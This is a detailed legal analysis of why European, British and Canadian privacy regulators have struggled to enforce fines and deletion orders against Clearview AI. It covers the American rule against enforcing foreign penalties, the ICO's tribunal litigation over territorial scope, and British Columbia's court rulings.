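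The rules on jurisdiction may also help explain Clearview's silence. Under the uniform act, a defendant who voluntarily goes to the foreign court and argues the merits can't later argue in an American court that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *GDPR and the Uniform Foreign Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* raises the question of whether an American company with no European assets should even hire a European lawyer. Staying away is a reasonable precaution against damages claims, but it is less necessary against fines, which American courts would refuse to enforce anyway. The act also lets a defendant appear solely to contest jurisdiction.

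### No treaty fills the gap

A treaty could override the American rule, but no existing treaty does. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention has applied in the EU since September 2023. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it when Kastlová wrote. Even if the United States ratified it, the convention would not cover the fines, because it excludes administrative matters. It also excludes "privacy", which it does not define, so compensation claims under the GDPR might fall outside it too.

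Article 50 of the GDPR requires the European Commission and national regulators to develop ways of cooperating with countries outside the EU. It also mentions mutual assistance through "notification, complaint referral, investigative assistance and information exchange". That covers most of what a regulator needs to build a case, but not the recognition or collection of a fine. American authorities have no obligations under the article, because an EU regulation can bind only the European side.

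The EDPB has since looked at what more regulators could do. *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation* (Kastlova, 2025) compares data protection with consumer and competition law, where authorities also have to cooperate across borders. According to *Unlocking Global Data Protection*, a summary of the study published by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, authorities often read Article 50 narrowly and need further agreements before they can use it. The study concentrates on countries whose privacy laws the EU has recognised as adequate. The United States has that status only for companies that join a particular transfer scheme, so the study is of limited use against Clearview.

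Cooperation with the United States on privacy enforcement is mostly voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the Garante approached, signed legally non-binding memoranda on privacy enforcement with the Irish regulator in 2013 and the Dutch one in 2019. The Dutch memorandum covers only practices that both countries' laws forbid in the same or a substantially similar form. The United States and EU countries have binding agreements on legal assistance, but these cover criminal matters.

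### Italy asks the FTC

Italy had no such memorandum in the spring of 2024. But a year later, according to Biometric Update, the Garante's Guido Scorza suggested that an American judge could issue an enforcement order once the FTC had helped to notify Clearview. The first report of the plan, *Clearview AI may face enforcement of Italian privacy watchdog's GDPR decision* (Newman, 2025), was more about the order to delete data than the fine.

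Scorza's plan was more plausible for the deletion order than for the fine, but still unlikely to succeed. Notice would be only the first step toward payment of the €20 million, which the American rule would still block. A deletion order doesn't demand money, and Kastlová thinks an American court could in theory enforce one if its purpose was not to punish, but rates the prospects as "uncertain at best". The judge would decide what remedy to grant, if any, and would have to consider whether it restricted free speech.

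Little seems to have come of it. In June 2025, two months after Scorza spoke, the fine was still unpaid and the data was still on Clearview's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. No later report shows that the FTC delivered the papers or that Italy went to an American court. France has reportedly approached the FTC too, with no known result.

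The FTC has little reason to make this a priority. Clearview's customers include other parts of the federal government, and the Trump administration has treated European sanctions on American technology companies as unfair. The Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* has also raised questions in Europe about how independent the FTC still is from the president.

### The representative who was never appointed

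The GDPR's drafters foresaw part of this problem when they wrote Article 27, which requires some companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Sedona Conference points out that, according to the regulation's preamble, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company doesn't comply.

If Clearview had appointed a representative in the EU, Greece and Italy could have sent their letters there instead of going through the consulate, but the representative would probably not have paid the fines. Under the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, regulators can address a fine to the representative, who is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records. Clearview could also have appointed a small Dublin firm with little money of its own.

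When a company ignores the duty to appoint a representative, the usual sanction is another fine. The AP had already fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses, €525,000 for having no representative. It then wanted to know how to collect the money in the United States. Kastlová wrote the 2024 study largely to answer that question, using the Locatefamily fine as the practical example.

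The study is dated 17 April 2024, and the AP signed its decision against Clearview 29 days later. So the AP, which imposed the largest fine, had already asked whether it could collect such fines in America, and very probably knew that it could not.

### Going after the directors

This may be why the AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said when the fine was announced that the AP would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable and fine them for directing the violations. The AP considered this a next step if the company's fines proved impossible to collect, according to Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024).

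According to Wolfsen's statement, which PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* repeats, directors are liable if they know that the company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it, and consciously let it continue. Knowledge should be easy to prove, because Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive, publicly rejected the French fine in 2022. A director could reply that he honestly believed the GDPR did not apply, but this is less convincing because the company has never tested that belief in an EU court. Ton-That has since left the job, but that wouldn't cancel his responsibility for the years when he held it.

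Collecting a fine from a director is harder. An American court would refuse to enforce a personal fine for the reasons given above, so a regulator could collect only if the director had money or property in Europe. An administrative fine also doesn't allow anyone to arrest a director at an airport.

The AP confirmed in April 2025 that its inquiry was continuing, and it had urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties, according to Solomon. That appeal suggests it doubted whether its existing powers were enough. It has announced no fine against a director, and no result of the inquiry is public.

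### The Austrian criminal complaint

The privacy group noyb tried criminal law instead. On 28 October 2025 it announced a complaint to Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some misuse of personal data a crime. It covers, among others, people who use illegally obtained personal data to enrich themselves unlawfully. The maximum sentence is one year in prison.

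The complaint targets Clearview's executives, who noyb said could face jail, particularly if they travelled to Europe. CyberInsider added that they might risk arrest on entering the EU, and that prosecutors could use Europe's arrangements for cooperation between police forces and courts.

Section 63 carries a maximum sentence of one year. That is just long enough for a European arrest warrant for a suspect, but the extradition agreement between the EU and the United States requires a maximum of more than one year. Austria could therefore ask Germany to arrest a Clearview manager who changed planes in Frankfurt, though a German court might first ask whether the conduct was also a crime in Germany. A manager who stayed in New York would be safe from extradition for this offence.

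A prosecution could also help by bringing the case under the treaties on criminal legal assistance, which bind the American authorities in a way that the FTC's memoranda do not. Austria might then get documents or testimony from the United States, although the conditions differ by treaty. Kastlová notes that some treaties let the Americans refuse a request that needs a court order if the conduct is not an offence under American law. Even with this assistance, a prosecution would not help to collect the older fines.

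Stealing a bike is a crime everywhere, but scraping public photographs generally isn't, which weakens the comparison noyb's founder Max Schrems made when he said, "We even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes." Prosecutors would also have to prove what Clearview's managers intended, and explain why Austrian criminal law covers work done on servers in Virginia. The Austrian regulator's 2023 ruling would help them show that the processing was illegal, but not that anybody meant to profit unlawfully.

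A criminal complaint is only a request to prosecutors, and it puts no one at legal risk until they act on it. By December 2026, thirteen months after the complaint, there was no public sign of an investigation, charge or arrest warrant.

### "Unlawful" and "unenforceable"

Clearview's Jack Mulcaire called the Dutch decision both "unlawful" and "unenforceable", which are separate claims. He is mostly right that it is unenforceable, and the EDPB's own expert agrees as far as the United States is concerned, but that does not show that it is unlawful. Since the *Lotus* case of 1927, international law has given states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but almost none to use force or official power there. A fine can therefore be valid under Dutch law even if it cannot be enforced in the United States.

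Kastlová calls the lawfulness of the GDPR's reach under international law "questionable at best", because a state that regulates foreign conduct for its effects at home is supposed to show that those effects are substantial. Article 3(2) applies to any company that targets or monitors people in the EU, however small the effects. This is a stronger objection than Clearview's usual one, that it has no customers in Europe.

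The argument would also suit some other company better, because Clearview has made a very large number of people in Europe searchable by face, and it would be odd to call that effect insubstantial. The regulators answer that a company can't escape the law by choosing where to put its office. Wolfsen said that Clearview could not go on violating Europeans' rights "and get away with it". The regulators have the better legal case, and Clearview has not asked any court in the EU to decide otherwise.

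Clearview's conduct in Britain also suggests that it does not consider foreign orders meaningless. It has fought the ICO through the tribunals for years, and in October 2026 Burt reported that the company had argued an order to delete data could end its business. That may be a lawyer's exaggeration, but it would be an unusual claim to make about an order that nobody could enforce.

### What an unpaid fine still does

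Clearview still owes the fines. If it opened an office in the EU, or a European customer owed it money, the authorities could try to seize those assets. Dutch authorities have five years from the payment deadline to collect, so until about 2029, but a formal demand restarts the period. Anyone planning to bring Clearview into the European market would have to deal with up to €95.7 million in fines and penalties, as well as the orders to stop.

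Clearview closed its few European trial accounts in March 2020, almost two years before the first fine, so the fines can't be the reason it left. They may help to keep it out, but other rules would do that anyway. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, so Clearview couldn't legally sell its present product in the EU even if it paid every fine.

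The fines have been useful to other authorities even though nobody has collected them. The AP used the earlier fines to justify its own heavier one, and it has warned Dutch organisations that they risk large penalties if they use Clearview's service.

The legal scholar Christopher Kuner, whom Kastlová quotes, sees a rule like Article 3(2) mainly as a way of putting foreign companies on notice. Dan Svantesson calls this "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that a rule without enforcement can still matter to a company that cares about its reputation. But harm to its reputation in Europe is a weak threat to Clearview, because its main customers are American police forces and immigration officers, who have no obvious reason to care about a Dutch fine.

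Failing to collect the fines also harms the regulators. Omer Tene and Christopher Wolf warned in 2013, while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR, that "unenforceable legislation brings the law into disrepute". The advertised size of Clearview's database has more than tripled since Italy announced the first of the large fines in March 2022.

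## Does British data protection law reach a company that serves only foreign police?

Clearview stopped answering the EU's regulators, but it has fought the British regulator, the ICO, in court for more than four years. It won in October 2023, when the First-tier Tribunal held that the ICO had no power to fine it, and lost in October 2025, when the Upper Tribunal held that the ICO did. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to the second ruling in October 2026 and had published no judgment by early December. The dispute so far is about whether British law applies to a company that has no office in Britain and serves only foreign police forces and security agencies, and their contractors. None of these judges has yet had to decide whether Clearview broke that law.

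### The fine and the notice

In 2021 the ICO said it planned to fine Clearview just over £17 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *ICO Appeal Overturns Clearview GDPR Decision* (2025). On 18 May 2022, after a joint investigation with Australia's regulator, the ICO issued a penalty notice for £7,552,800, which was €9 million converted at the exchange rate of 25 April.

According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the ICO found breaches of nine articles of the GDPR and a failure to carry out the risk assessment that Article 35 requires. Most of these findings resemble those of the Italian and Greek regulators, but the ICO also found breaches of the rights to have data corrected or erased and to object to its use, and of the rules on automated decisions. Italy's Garante had dropped the charge on automated decisions three months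 earlier for lack of evidence.

A separate enforcement notice issued the same day ordered Clearview to delete the data it held on UK residents and stop scraping more, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Wins Boost In Challenge of UK Data Privacy Fine* (2023) reported.

Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022, denying every breach and that the ICO had any power over it. The First-tier Tribunal considered the ICO's power first, since it would not need to decide on the breaches if Clearview was right about that. It heard three days of argument that November and took almost eleven months to decide. The judge apologised for the delay.

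For the law to apply, Clearview had to fall within both its territorial scope, which depended on the monitoring test, and its material scope. Because of Brexit, the EU's regulation governs what Clearview did up to the end of 2020, and the UK's version governs what it did afterwards. The two versions put the relevant exclusion in different articles, but everyone agreed that the result was the same.

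### The first ruling: the police monitor, Clearview helps

The GDPR defines neither "behaviour" nor "monitoring". The First-tier Tribunal proposed that a description of behaviour includes a verb. Its examples of behaviour are where a person is, what they are doing, carrying or wearing, and whom they associate with. It excluded height, hair colour, age and name. The test isn't very precise, since "has brown hair" also contains a verb, but the examples make the intention clear enough.

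To interpret "monitoring", the tribunal looked to the regulation's preamble, where the test is whether people "are tracked on the internet". It pointed out that tracking can mean finding somebody once as well as following them over time, so a single search may be enough. A police officer using Clearview might find out where a person was at one moment, upload the same face again every few weeks, or piece together a story from the pictures that one search returns. Identifying someone would not by itself be monitoring, but investigators rarely stop there. The evidence included a wanted person whom the authorities located through Clearview and arrested using travel plans the person had posted online.

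So Clearview's clients monitor people. The ICO also argued, as a fallback, that Clearview itself monitors people when it sorts face vectors by similarity, though the ICO had not clearly set out this argument in its notices. The tribunal disagreed, calling the sorting "an automated, mathematical exercise" that uses no information about what people do.

Article 3(2)(b) covers processing "related to" monitoring, so it could apply to Clearview even if only its clients did the monitoring. The tribunal divided the company's work into building the database, for which Clearview alone was responsible, and running searches, for which it shared responsibility with the client. The tribunal thought the database was closely enough connected to the monitoring because clients could not monitor anyone in this way without it and it had no other purpose.

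The tribunal still had to find that some of this monitoring concerned behaviour in the UK. Clearview had never worked out how many of its pictures came from there. The tribunal inferred that the database must contain some UK pictures, given its size and how much the British use social media. It accepted that a foreign police force investigating crime at home was less likely to turn up a British resident. But because crime crosses borders, it concluded that the clients were more likely than not monitoring some behaviour in the UK. This is the weakest finding in the ruling. Clearview later challenged it for lack of evidence, but the challenge failed.

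### How foreign customers took Clearview outside the law

Having lost on territory, Clearview won on material scope. The exclusion at issue, Article 2(2)(a), removes any processing that forms part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law". The First-tier Tribunal's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Policing and national security work by foreign governments falls outside EU law. The ICO had conceded this, because one state cannot bind another.
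2. All of Clearview's clients, including the private contractors, do work of this kind.
3. They use Clearview's service for that work.
4. Clearview's own processing therefore falls outside EU law too.

The second and third steps rested on the testimony of Clearview's general counsel, Thomas Mulcaire, which the ICO had not challenged. The fourth step does not follow from the first three, which concern only the clients and do not explain why a customer's exemption should extend to its supplier. A caterer serving a foreign embassy, for example, still has to follow food hygiene rules.

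The notices were therefore unlawful. A month later, on 17 November 2023, the ICO announced that it was seeking permission to appeal, according to RPC's *Clearview AI cleared of £7.5m ICO fine for processing data outside the*. Mulcaire called the appeal "meritless", and the company later called it "completely unprincipled", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI clarifies GDPR scope*.

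The ICO did not get permission to appeal until January 2025. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the case that June and let Privacy International, a campaign group, join in support of the ICO. The group submitted the Greek, Austrian and Dutch regulators' decisions against Clearview, but the judges gave these no weight because they would not admit new factual material at that stage.

### Why a private company cannot borrow a state's immunity

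The Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on three of its four grounds. It found the first ruling's reasons on material scope "very sparse indeed" and called the conclusion about Clearview itself a non sequitur. That alone was an error of law, but the judges also decided for themselves what Article 2(2)(a) means, with three readings to choose from.

Privacy International said the exclusion only separates the EU's powers from those its member states have kept, such as national security. On this reading, it does not concern foreign states, which international law already protects. The ICO thought it also covered the activities of foreign states, because sovereign states owe each other respect. Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, said its purpose was to protect private companies whose processing is closely connected to a foreign state's work. Otherwise, she argued, Europe could indirectly regulate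 foreign governments by regulating their suppliers.

The judges accepted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had already said that the exceptions must be read strictly. Proops had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges replied that it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who never joined. She objected that this reading made the exclusion pointless, because the member states kept those powers anyway. The judges agreed that reassuring the member states was a modest purpose, but thought it legitimate. The bigger problem with her own reading was that it required lawmakers to have deliberately exempted companies that international law left them free to regulate, and nothing in the text suggests that they did.

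Foreign states are exempt on both Privacy International's reading and the ICO's, so the choice between them made no practical difference. The question is whether Clearview can share that exemption. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, a separate body, which may be a private company, is immune only for things it does "in the exercise of sovereign authority", and only if the state would have been immune for doing the same. In an earlier case, *Koo*, the Court of Appeal had extended immunity to a bullion bank, but the bank was acting as a central bank's agent. Clearview said that it was not its clients' agent and did not carry out state activities. It sells them a service on commercial terms. The judges knew of no authority that gives such a supplier immunity, even when its customer is a police force.

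Clearview relied on two arguments that make each other harder to believe. It argued that it shared its clients' exemption because its searches and their police work were "two sides of the same coin". It also argued that it was not responsible for their monitoring, because it was independent of them and did not know what they did with the results. The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can be closely involved in a search and know nothing about what follows.

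The judges saw separate tasks done one after another: the client uploads a face, Clearview searches, and the client uses the results. They thought the two parties were no more "merged" than any others who send each other data. The coin argument also covered only the moment of the search. Proops accepted that Clearview does plenty of processing before any client uploads a picture, and that this earlier processing does not overlap with the client's.

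Proops's best point was that if Britain makes Clearview remove British faces, a detective in Mexico City gets fewer results, so Britain has in some sense changed the tools of the Mexican police. That is true, but rules for suppliers always affect their customers, and Proops herself accepted that foreign states could do their work without Clearview.

The clients' own exemption was also less complete than the first ruling had assumed, because some clients are private contractors. The judges found no evidence that these contractors exercised sovereign authority, and said it was for Clearview to prove that they did. The judges kept the rest of the First-tier Tribunal's findings of fact.

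### Can a database monitor people before anyone searches it?

The ICO could have won on the clients' monitoring alone. But the Upper Tribunal also held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, so who its customers are matters much less.

The ICO's barrister, Jamie Susskind, gave the example of a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the recording, because it records them so that somebody can watch later if needed. They reasoned that Clearview likewise collects pictures so that clients can look people up later, and that the preamble's words about potential later profiling cover this. It also doesn't matter that Clearview sorts its data by face rather than by behaviour, because somebody who wanted to monitor people's behaviour would file the material under each person, not under "smoking" or "driving".

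The evidence included 93 pages of material about one man. Pictures showed him with a child and a possible partner, smoking, performing music, holding a large number of dollar bills and carrying a handgun in his belt or pocket. The material also included more than one police mugshot. The judges said Clearview had gathered and sorted all this before any client searched for him.

This part of the ruling is the most open to challenge. The pictures were in the database beforehand, but it's less clear that they formed a file on one man. The First-tier Tribunal found only that the system groups similar vectors and leaves the client to judge whether two pictures match. The judges went somewhat beyond those findings when they called this a filing system "organised person-by-person". The hotel camera is also an imperfect comparison, because it records everything that happens in one place, while Clearview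 copies other people's pictures at irregular intervals and misses many.

The judges answered some of this. They accepted that merely gathering data about behaviour is unlikely to count as monitoring. The deciding factor for them was that Clearview also analyses and sorts the data, for the sole purpose of letting clients investigate people. The comparison with the camera works well, at least with regard to purpose.

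The judges also upheld the narrower route, which rests on the clients' monitoring. Proops argued that "related to" monitoring covers only the preparations of whoever does the monitoring. She said the same words introduce the test about offering goods and services, where they cover only the company making the offer. The judges replied that each test describes its own relationship. The regulation also refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour without specifying who does it. They cited an example from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, which treat an American firm as covered when it maintains an app for a Canadian developer who uses it to monitor people in the EU. Responding to a similar example, Clearview said that such a firm acts on its customer's instructions, whereas Clearview is independent.

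Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the matter. She relied instead on a rule that laws should apply abroad as little as their wording allows. Her best authority was a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that a statute did not let the Serious Fraud Office demand documents from KBR, an American company with no presence in Britain. But that statute did not mention foreign companies, which Article 3(2) of the GDPR was written to cover.

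The ICO's one defeat concerned Clearview's trial period in Britain, when police and government bodies ran 721 searches. The ICO relied on the trial in its penalty notice but left it out of its arguments on jurisdiction before the First-tier Tribunal, including its 77-page written response. The Upper Tribunal would not let the ICO argue that the first judges had overlooked the trial. The omission may hurt the ICO's case, because the clients in the trial were British and Clearview could not have defended those searches by pointing to foreign governments.

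### Three grounds in the Court of Appeal

By 19 December 2025, the Upper Tribunal had given Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO. The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. All six barristers, three for Clearview and three for the regulator, came from the same London chambers, 11KBW, according to an announcement on the first day (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

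The best public account of the arguments is by Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. It relies on an 18-page submission by Privacy International, so it gives Clearview's case in an opponent's words. Clearview has three grounds:

1. It does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
2. Its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its clients.
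3. Even if it is, the processing escapes the law because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

To win the appeal, Clearview must succeed on the first ground and on either the second or the third. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal fails whoever its clients are, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities.

| Does Clearview itself monitor? | Is its work related to its clients' monitoring? | Do foreign state clients take it outside the law? | Result |
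|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | The ICO had power to act |
| No | No | Does not arise | The ICO had no power |
| No | Yes | Yes | The ICO had no power |
| No | Yes | No | The ICO had power to act |

On the first ground, according to Burt, Clearview repeated that its technology does not monitor behaviour. Privacy International supported the ICO on the first two grounds and concentrated on the third, arguing that only governments can claim the protection given to governments.

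Clearview had put the third point more carefully to the Upper Tribunal. It argued that if only foreign police do the monitoring, and the GDPR doesn't apply to them, the monitoring cannot bring their supplier within the law. The judges answered that Article 3(2) is about where the monitored people are, not who is monitoring them. They added that the ICO had sent its notices to Clearview, not to the police.

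Clearview's chances look better on the first ground than on the second, because the two tribunals disagreed about the first and both rejected the second. The third is the hardest to predict because, as the Upper Tribunal observed, neither side had found any authority on it. If Clearview wins, it will probably be on the first and third grounds together.

### What each outcome would mean

If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which would have to decide whether Clearview broke the articles the ICO listed and whether £7,552,800 was a proper penalty. The tribunal can uphold the notices, cancel them or substitute different ones. Clearview could also argue there that the notices are disproportionate, which the Upper Tribunal thought irrelevant to jurisdiction but relevant to this later stage. It would presumably raise its claim that deletion could end its business then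 too.

The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the findings or the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) correctly reports. Biometric Update's headline that the tribunal "reinstates" the fine was therefore premature.

If Clearview won on the first two grounds, the effects would extend well beyond facial recognition. This part of the law would not apply to a foreign company that compiled data on people in Britain and sold it to others for monitoring, so long as the company did no monitoring itself. The First-tier Tribunal feared that companies would then avoid the law by dividing the work between them. The Upper Tribunal was less worried, because a firm that collects data on another's behalf would be its agent. But a supplier that builds its own database and sells access to any customer is not acting as an agent, so it would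 still fall outside this part of the law.

A win on the first and third grounds would be narrower, protecting only companies that serve foreign states. British data protection law would still apply to a company that sold the same database to foreign banks or employers. It might also still apply to some of Clearview's work, given the doubts about its private contractor clients.

The losing side could ask to appeal to the Supreme Court. A British judgment would not bind courts in the EU or undo the fines there, but the disputed words are the same in the UK and EU versions of the GDPR. No court in the EU is known to have ruled on Clearview's arguments.

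Meanwhile the ICO has collected nothing. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it cannot recover a penalty while an appeal against the penalty is pending, and a company need not obey an enforcement notice while its appeal against the notice is pending. So Clearview can lawfully keep its British data and its money for now, whereas in the EU it must defy final orders to do so. Even if the ICO wins on every point, it will still face the American rule against collecting foreign penalties. PLC Magazine's *UK GDPR extraterritoriality* (2023) warned that pursuing a foreign company with no British office is difficult unless the company takes part in the proceedings. Clearview has taken part, but the hearing on whether the fine was justified has yet to begin, more than four years after the ICO issued it.

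## What happened to the Canadian orders?

British Columbia, Alberta and Québec each ordered Clearview in December 2021 to stop collecting facial images of people in the province and to delete the ones it had. Clearview challenged all three orders in court. British Columbia's order has survived two rounds of litigation and Alberta's has survived one, although the Alberta judge struck out part of that province's privacy rules for restricting free expression too much. No court is known to have decided whether the Québec order is valid. Clearview had left the Canadian market before any of the orders, and it does not appear to have deleted anything because of them.

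### Three recommendations

The privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec began a joint investigation in early 2020, after press reports that Clearview was marketing its service to Canadian clients. Clearview withdrew from Canada that July, during the investigation. Its users had included the federal police, and the federal commissioner later ruled their hundreds of searches unlawful as well, according to Digital Watch's *Canadian privacy regulators rule that police use of Clearview AI technology violated*.

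On 2 February 2021, the commissioners reported in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) that Clearview had collected more than three billion images, including images of millions of Canadians, without the knowledge or consent of the people pictured. The federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, said, "What Clearview has done is mass surveillance, and it is illegal" (quoted in IAPP's *Canadian authorities determine facial recognition firm violated privacy laws*).

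The commissioners found that Clearview had not asked for consent, which Canadian privacy statutes require unless an exception applies. They also found that a reasonable person would not consider its purpose appropriate. To judge the purpose, they weighed how sensitive the information was, whether Clearview had a legitimate need for it, whether collecting it met that need, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy.

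The Canadian regulators called the information extremely sensitive because a face rarely changes, the database included children, and Clearview collected billions of faces indiscriminately. People had posted their pictures for social or professional reasons unrelated to policing. Clearview's use of them could expose people to embarrassment, investigation or misidentification, although the vast majority would never be involved in a crime. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had told Clearview to stop scraping their sites, but it continued.

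Clearview replied that it gave the police a quick and accurate tool for the public's benefit, and that the police were responsible for any harm that resulted. It made much the same argument in Italy later that year.

The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting, using and disclosing facial data from people in Canada, and delete the data it already held. Clearview confirmed that it no longer served Canadian clients. It called the other two recommendations unjustified and said it could not comply with them in any case.

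### Orders without fines

The federal commissioner could do little about this refusal on his own. PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, lets him investigate and make recommendations, but he has to ask the Federal Court for a binding order. The regulators told Clearview in a letter, which the British Columbia commissioner's office (OIPC BC) quotes in its order, that he could generally apply to the court within a year of the report and that the three provincial authorities would seek binding orders of their own. The federal commissioner does not seem to have taken Clearview to court, though his office did sue Facebook in a case that has reached the Supreme Court.

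The British Columbia commissioner also asked about Illinois, where Clearview, facing a lawsuit, had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block customers from searching the ones it already had. Clearview told the commissioner that it could not take similar steps for British Columbia but did not explain why, and a court later held the lack of explanation against it.

In December 2021 the commissioner turned the recommendations into an order with three parts:

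- Clearview must not offer clients in British Columbia a service that uses the faces of people there without their consent.
- It must make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing those people's images and face vectors without consent.
- It must make "best efforts" to delete the images and vectors it has already collected without consent.

Unlike the Hamburg order, this one covered the photographs as well as the vectors. Alberta and Québec made similar orders.

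No fines followed because none of the provincial commissioners could impose a large one. In British Columbia and Alberta, a court can fine a company up to C$100,000 for disobeying a commissioner's order, but only after a prosecution. That maximum is less than the French regulator charged Clearview for a single day of delay. Québec's regulator did not gain the power to impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, until September 2023.

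The lack of fines may not have mattered much. The four EU fines are all larger than anything the provinces could have imposed, and nobody has collected them.

### What connects a web crawler to British Columbia?

Clearview applied for judicial review of the British Columbia order. A judge dismissed the application in December 2024, holding that Clearview needed consent even for pictures on a public profile, according to Torys' *Saving face(s)* (2025). On 18 February 2026 the province's Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Clearview's appeal.

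Clearview's main objection was constitutional. A Canadian province can make laws only for matters sufficiently connected to it, so its privacy act can bind an outside company only if the company's activities have a "real and substantial connection" to the province. The judges had to decide this without deferring to the commissioner.

The test comes from two Supreme Court cases, *Unifund* (2003) and *Sharp* (2023). A court first looks at how the province, the subject of the law and the outside company relate to one another. It then asks whether applying the law would respect other jurisdictions and be fair to the company. The connection has to be real, but it doesn't have to be the company's closest.

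This test is easier for a regulator to meet than the European one because it does not depend on whether Clearview monitors anybody's behaviour, a question the British tribunals and the Court of Appeal in London have spent years on.

The court considered Clearview's conduct before and after July 2020 separately. Clearview accepted that marketing its service to organisations in British Columbia before that date was a sufficient connection to the province. But it argued that a business it had since closed could not leave it subject to the province's law forever, because then a company that had once offered a free trial there could never escape the province's jurisdiction.

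Iyer replied that a regulator keeps its power over past wrongdoing, and its power to make orders about the future, after a company leaves. In *Sharp*, Québec's securities regulator asked a tribunal in 2017 for five-year bans against people it accused of inflating a share price in 2011–13. The Supreme Court let the case proceed even though they had stopped doing business in Québec by 2017. This argument is convincing up to a point, but it better supports an order to put right what Clearview did before it left than an order about faces it collects years afterwards.

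After July 2020 Clearview had no customers in British Columbia but kept copying pictures of people there. It relied on *SOCAN*, a 2004 Supreme Court case about music downloads, which lists the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user as the ones that matter online. Clearview said that there was no evidence of where its own servers or the social media companies' servers were, and that it had no end users in the province. The claim about its own servers is odd, because the UK tribunal had found in 2023 that they were in Virginia.

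The court thought that these factors matter less than they did twenty years ago, since people can upload and download from anywhere and a company can keep its servers wherever it likes. It drew instead on *Equustek*, in which British Columbia's courts had ordered Google to remove a seller's websites from its search results worldwide. Google had no office or servers in the province, but one appeal judge had reasoned that its crawler gathered information there as a key part of its business. Clearview also relies on a crawler that gathers information in the province.

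Clearview called the faces from British Columbia "incidental" to its business, because its software does not take people's location into account. The court drew the opposite conclusion, that access to the province must be essential to Clearview, because the company depends on collecting faces from all over the world and says it cannot leave British Columbia out.

That reasoning goes a little too far. A company that can't avoid collecting data from a place doesn't necessarily need that data, and Clearview's American customers would hardly notice if every face from British Columbia disappeared from its database. The court's stronger argument was that Clearview collected the data regularly and on a large scale. If Clearview were right, any company that gathered personal information with a global crawler could escape British Columbia's privacy law by selling the results elsewhere.

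Clearview warned that the province's law would then apply as soon as its crawler copied one photograph of one person there. The court answered that this was not such a case, because Clearview had collected billions of images and named no limit on what it takes. This leaves open how much scraping brings a company under the law. That hardly matters for Clearview, but a smaller company that copies a few thousand Canadian pictures by accident would have little guidance from the judgment on whether the law applies to it.

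Clearview also argued that it was unfair for many regulators to rule on the same conduct. The court quoted *Sharp*, where the judges had called such overlap "a feature, not a flaw" of securities regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because share fraud is illegal nearly everywhere and scraping public photographs is not. But Clearview did not identify any law requiring it to keep data on British Columbians' faces, so it could obey this order without breaking another country's rules.

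### Why a public profile is not a "publication"

British Columbia's act exempts publications such as books, magazines and newspapers from the consent rule, and Clearview argued that the exemption covers everything on the open web. On this question, the court only had to decide whether the commissioner's reasons, which he had adopted from the joint report, were sound enough to support his conclusion, even if it disagreed with him.

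Clearview said the act protects two equal rights, a person's right to privacy and a company's right to use information. The court rejected this because the act uses the word *right* for individuals and *need* for organisations. It accepted that privacy has nearly constitutional status in Canada and that exceptions to it should therefore be narrow.

It then considered the regulation's wording. When a law gives a list of examples, anything a court adds has to be of the same kind. A newspaper's writers create most of its content, even if readers can comment, whereas users create the content on social media. Other entries in the regulation also suggest a narrow exception. For instance, the regulation allows the use of telephone and professional directories only if people can refuse to be listed. The joint report had added that people can change or remove what they post on social media, and that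 treating all of it as a publication would take away that control.

This works well for Facebook but less well for a personal blog, because the blog's author writes nearly all of it, as a newspaper's authors do. The exception also expressly includes newspapers in electronic form, so it may cover some of the pictures Clearview copied from news sites.

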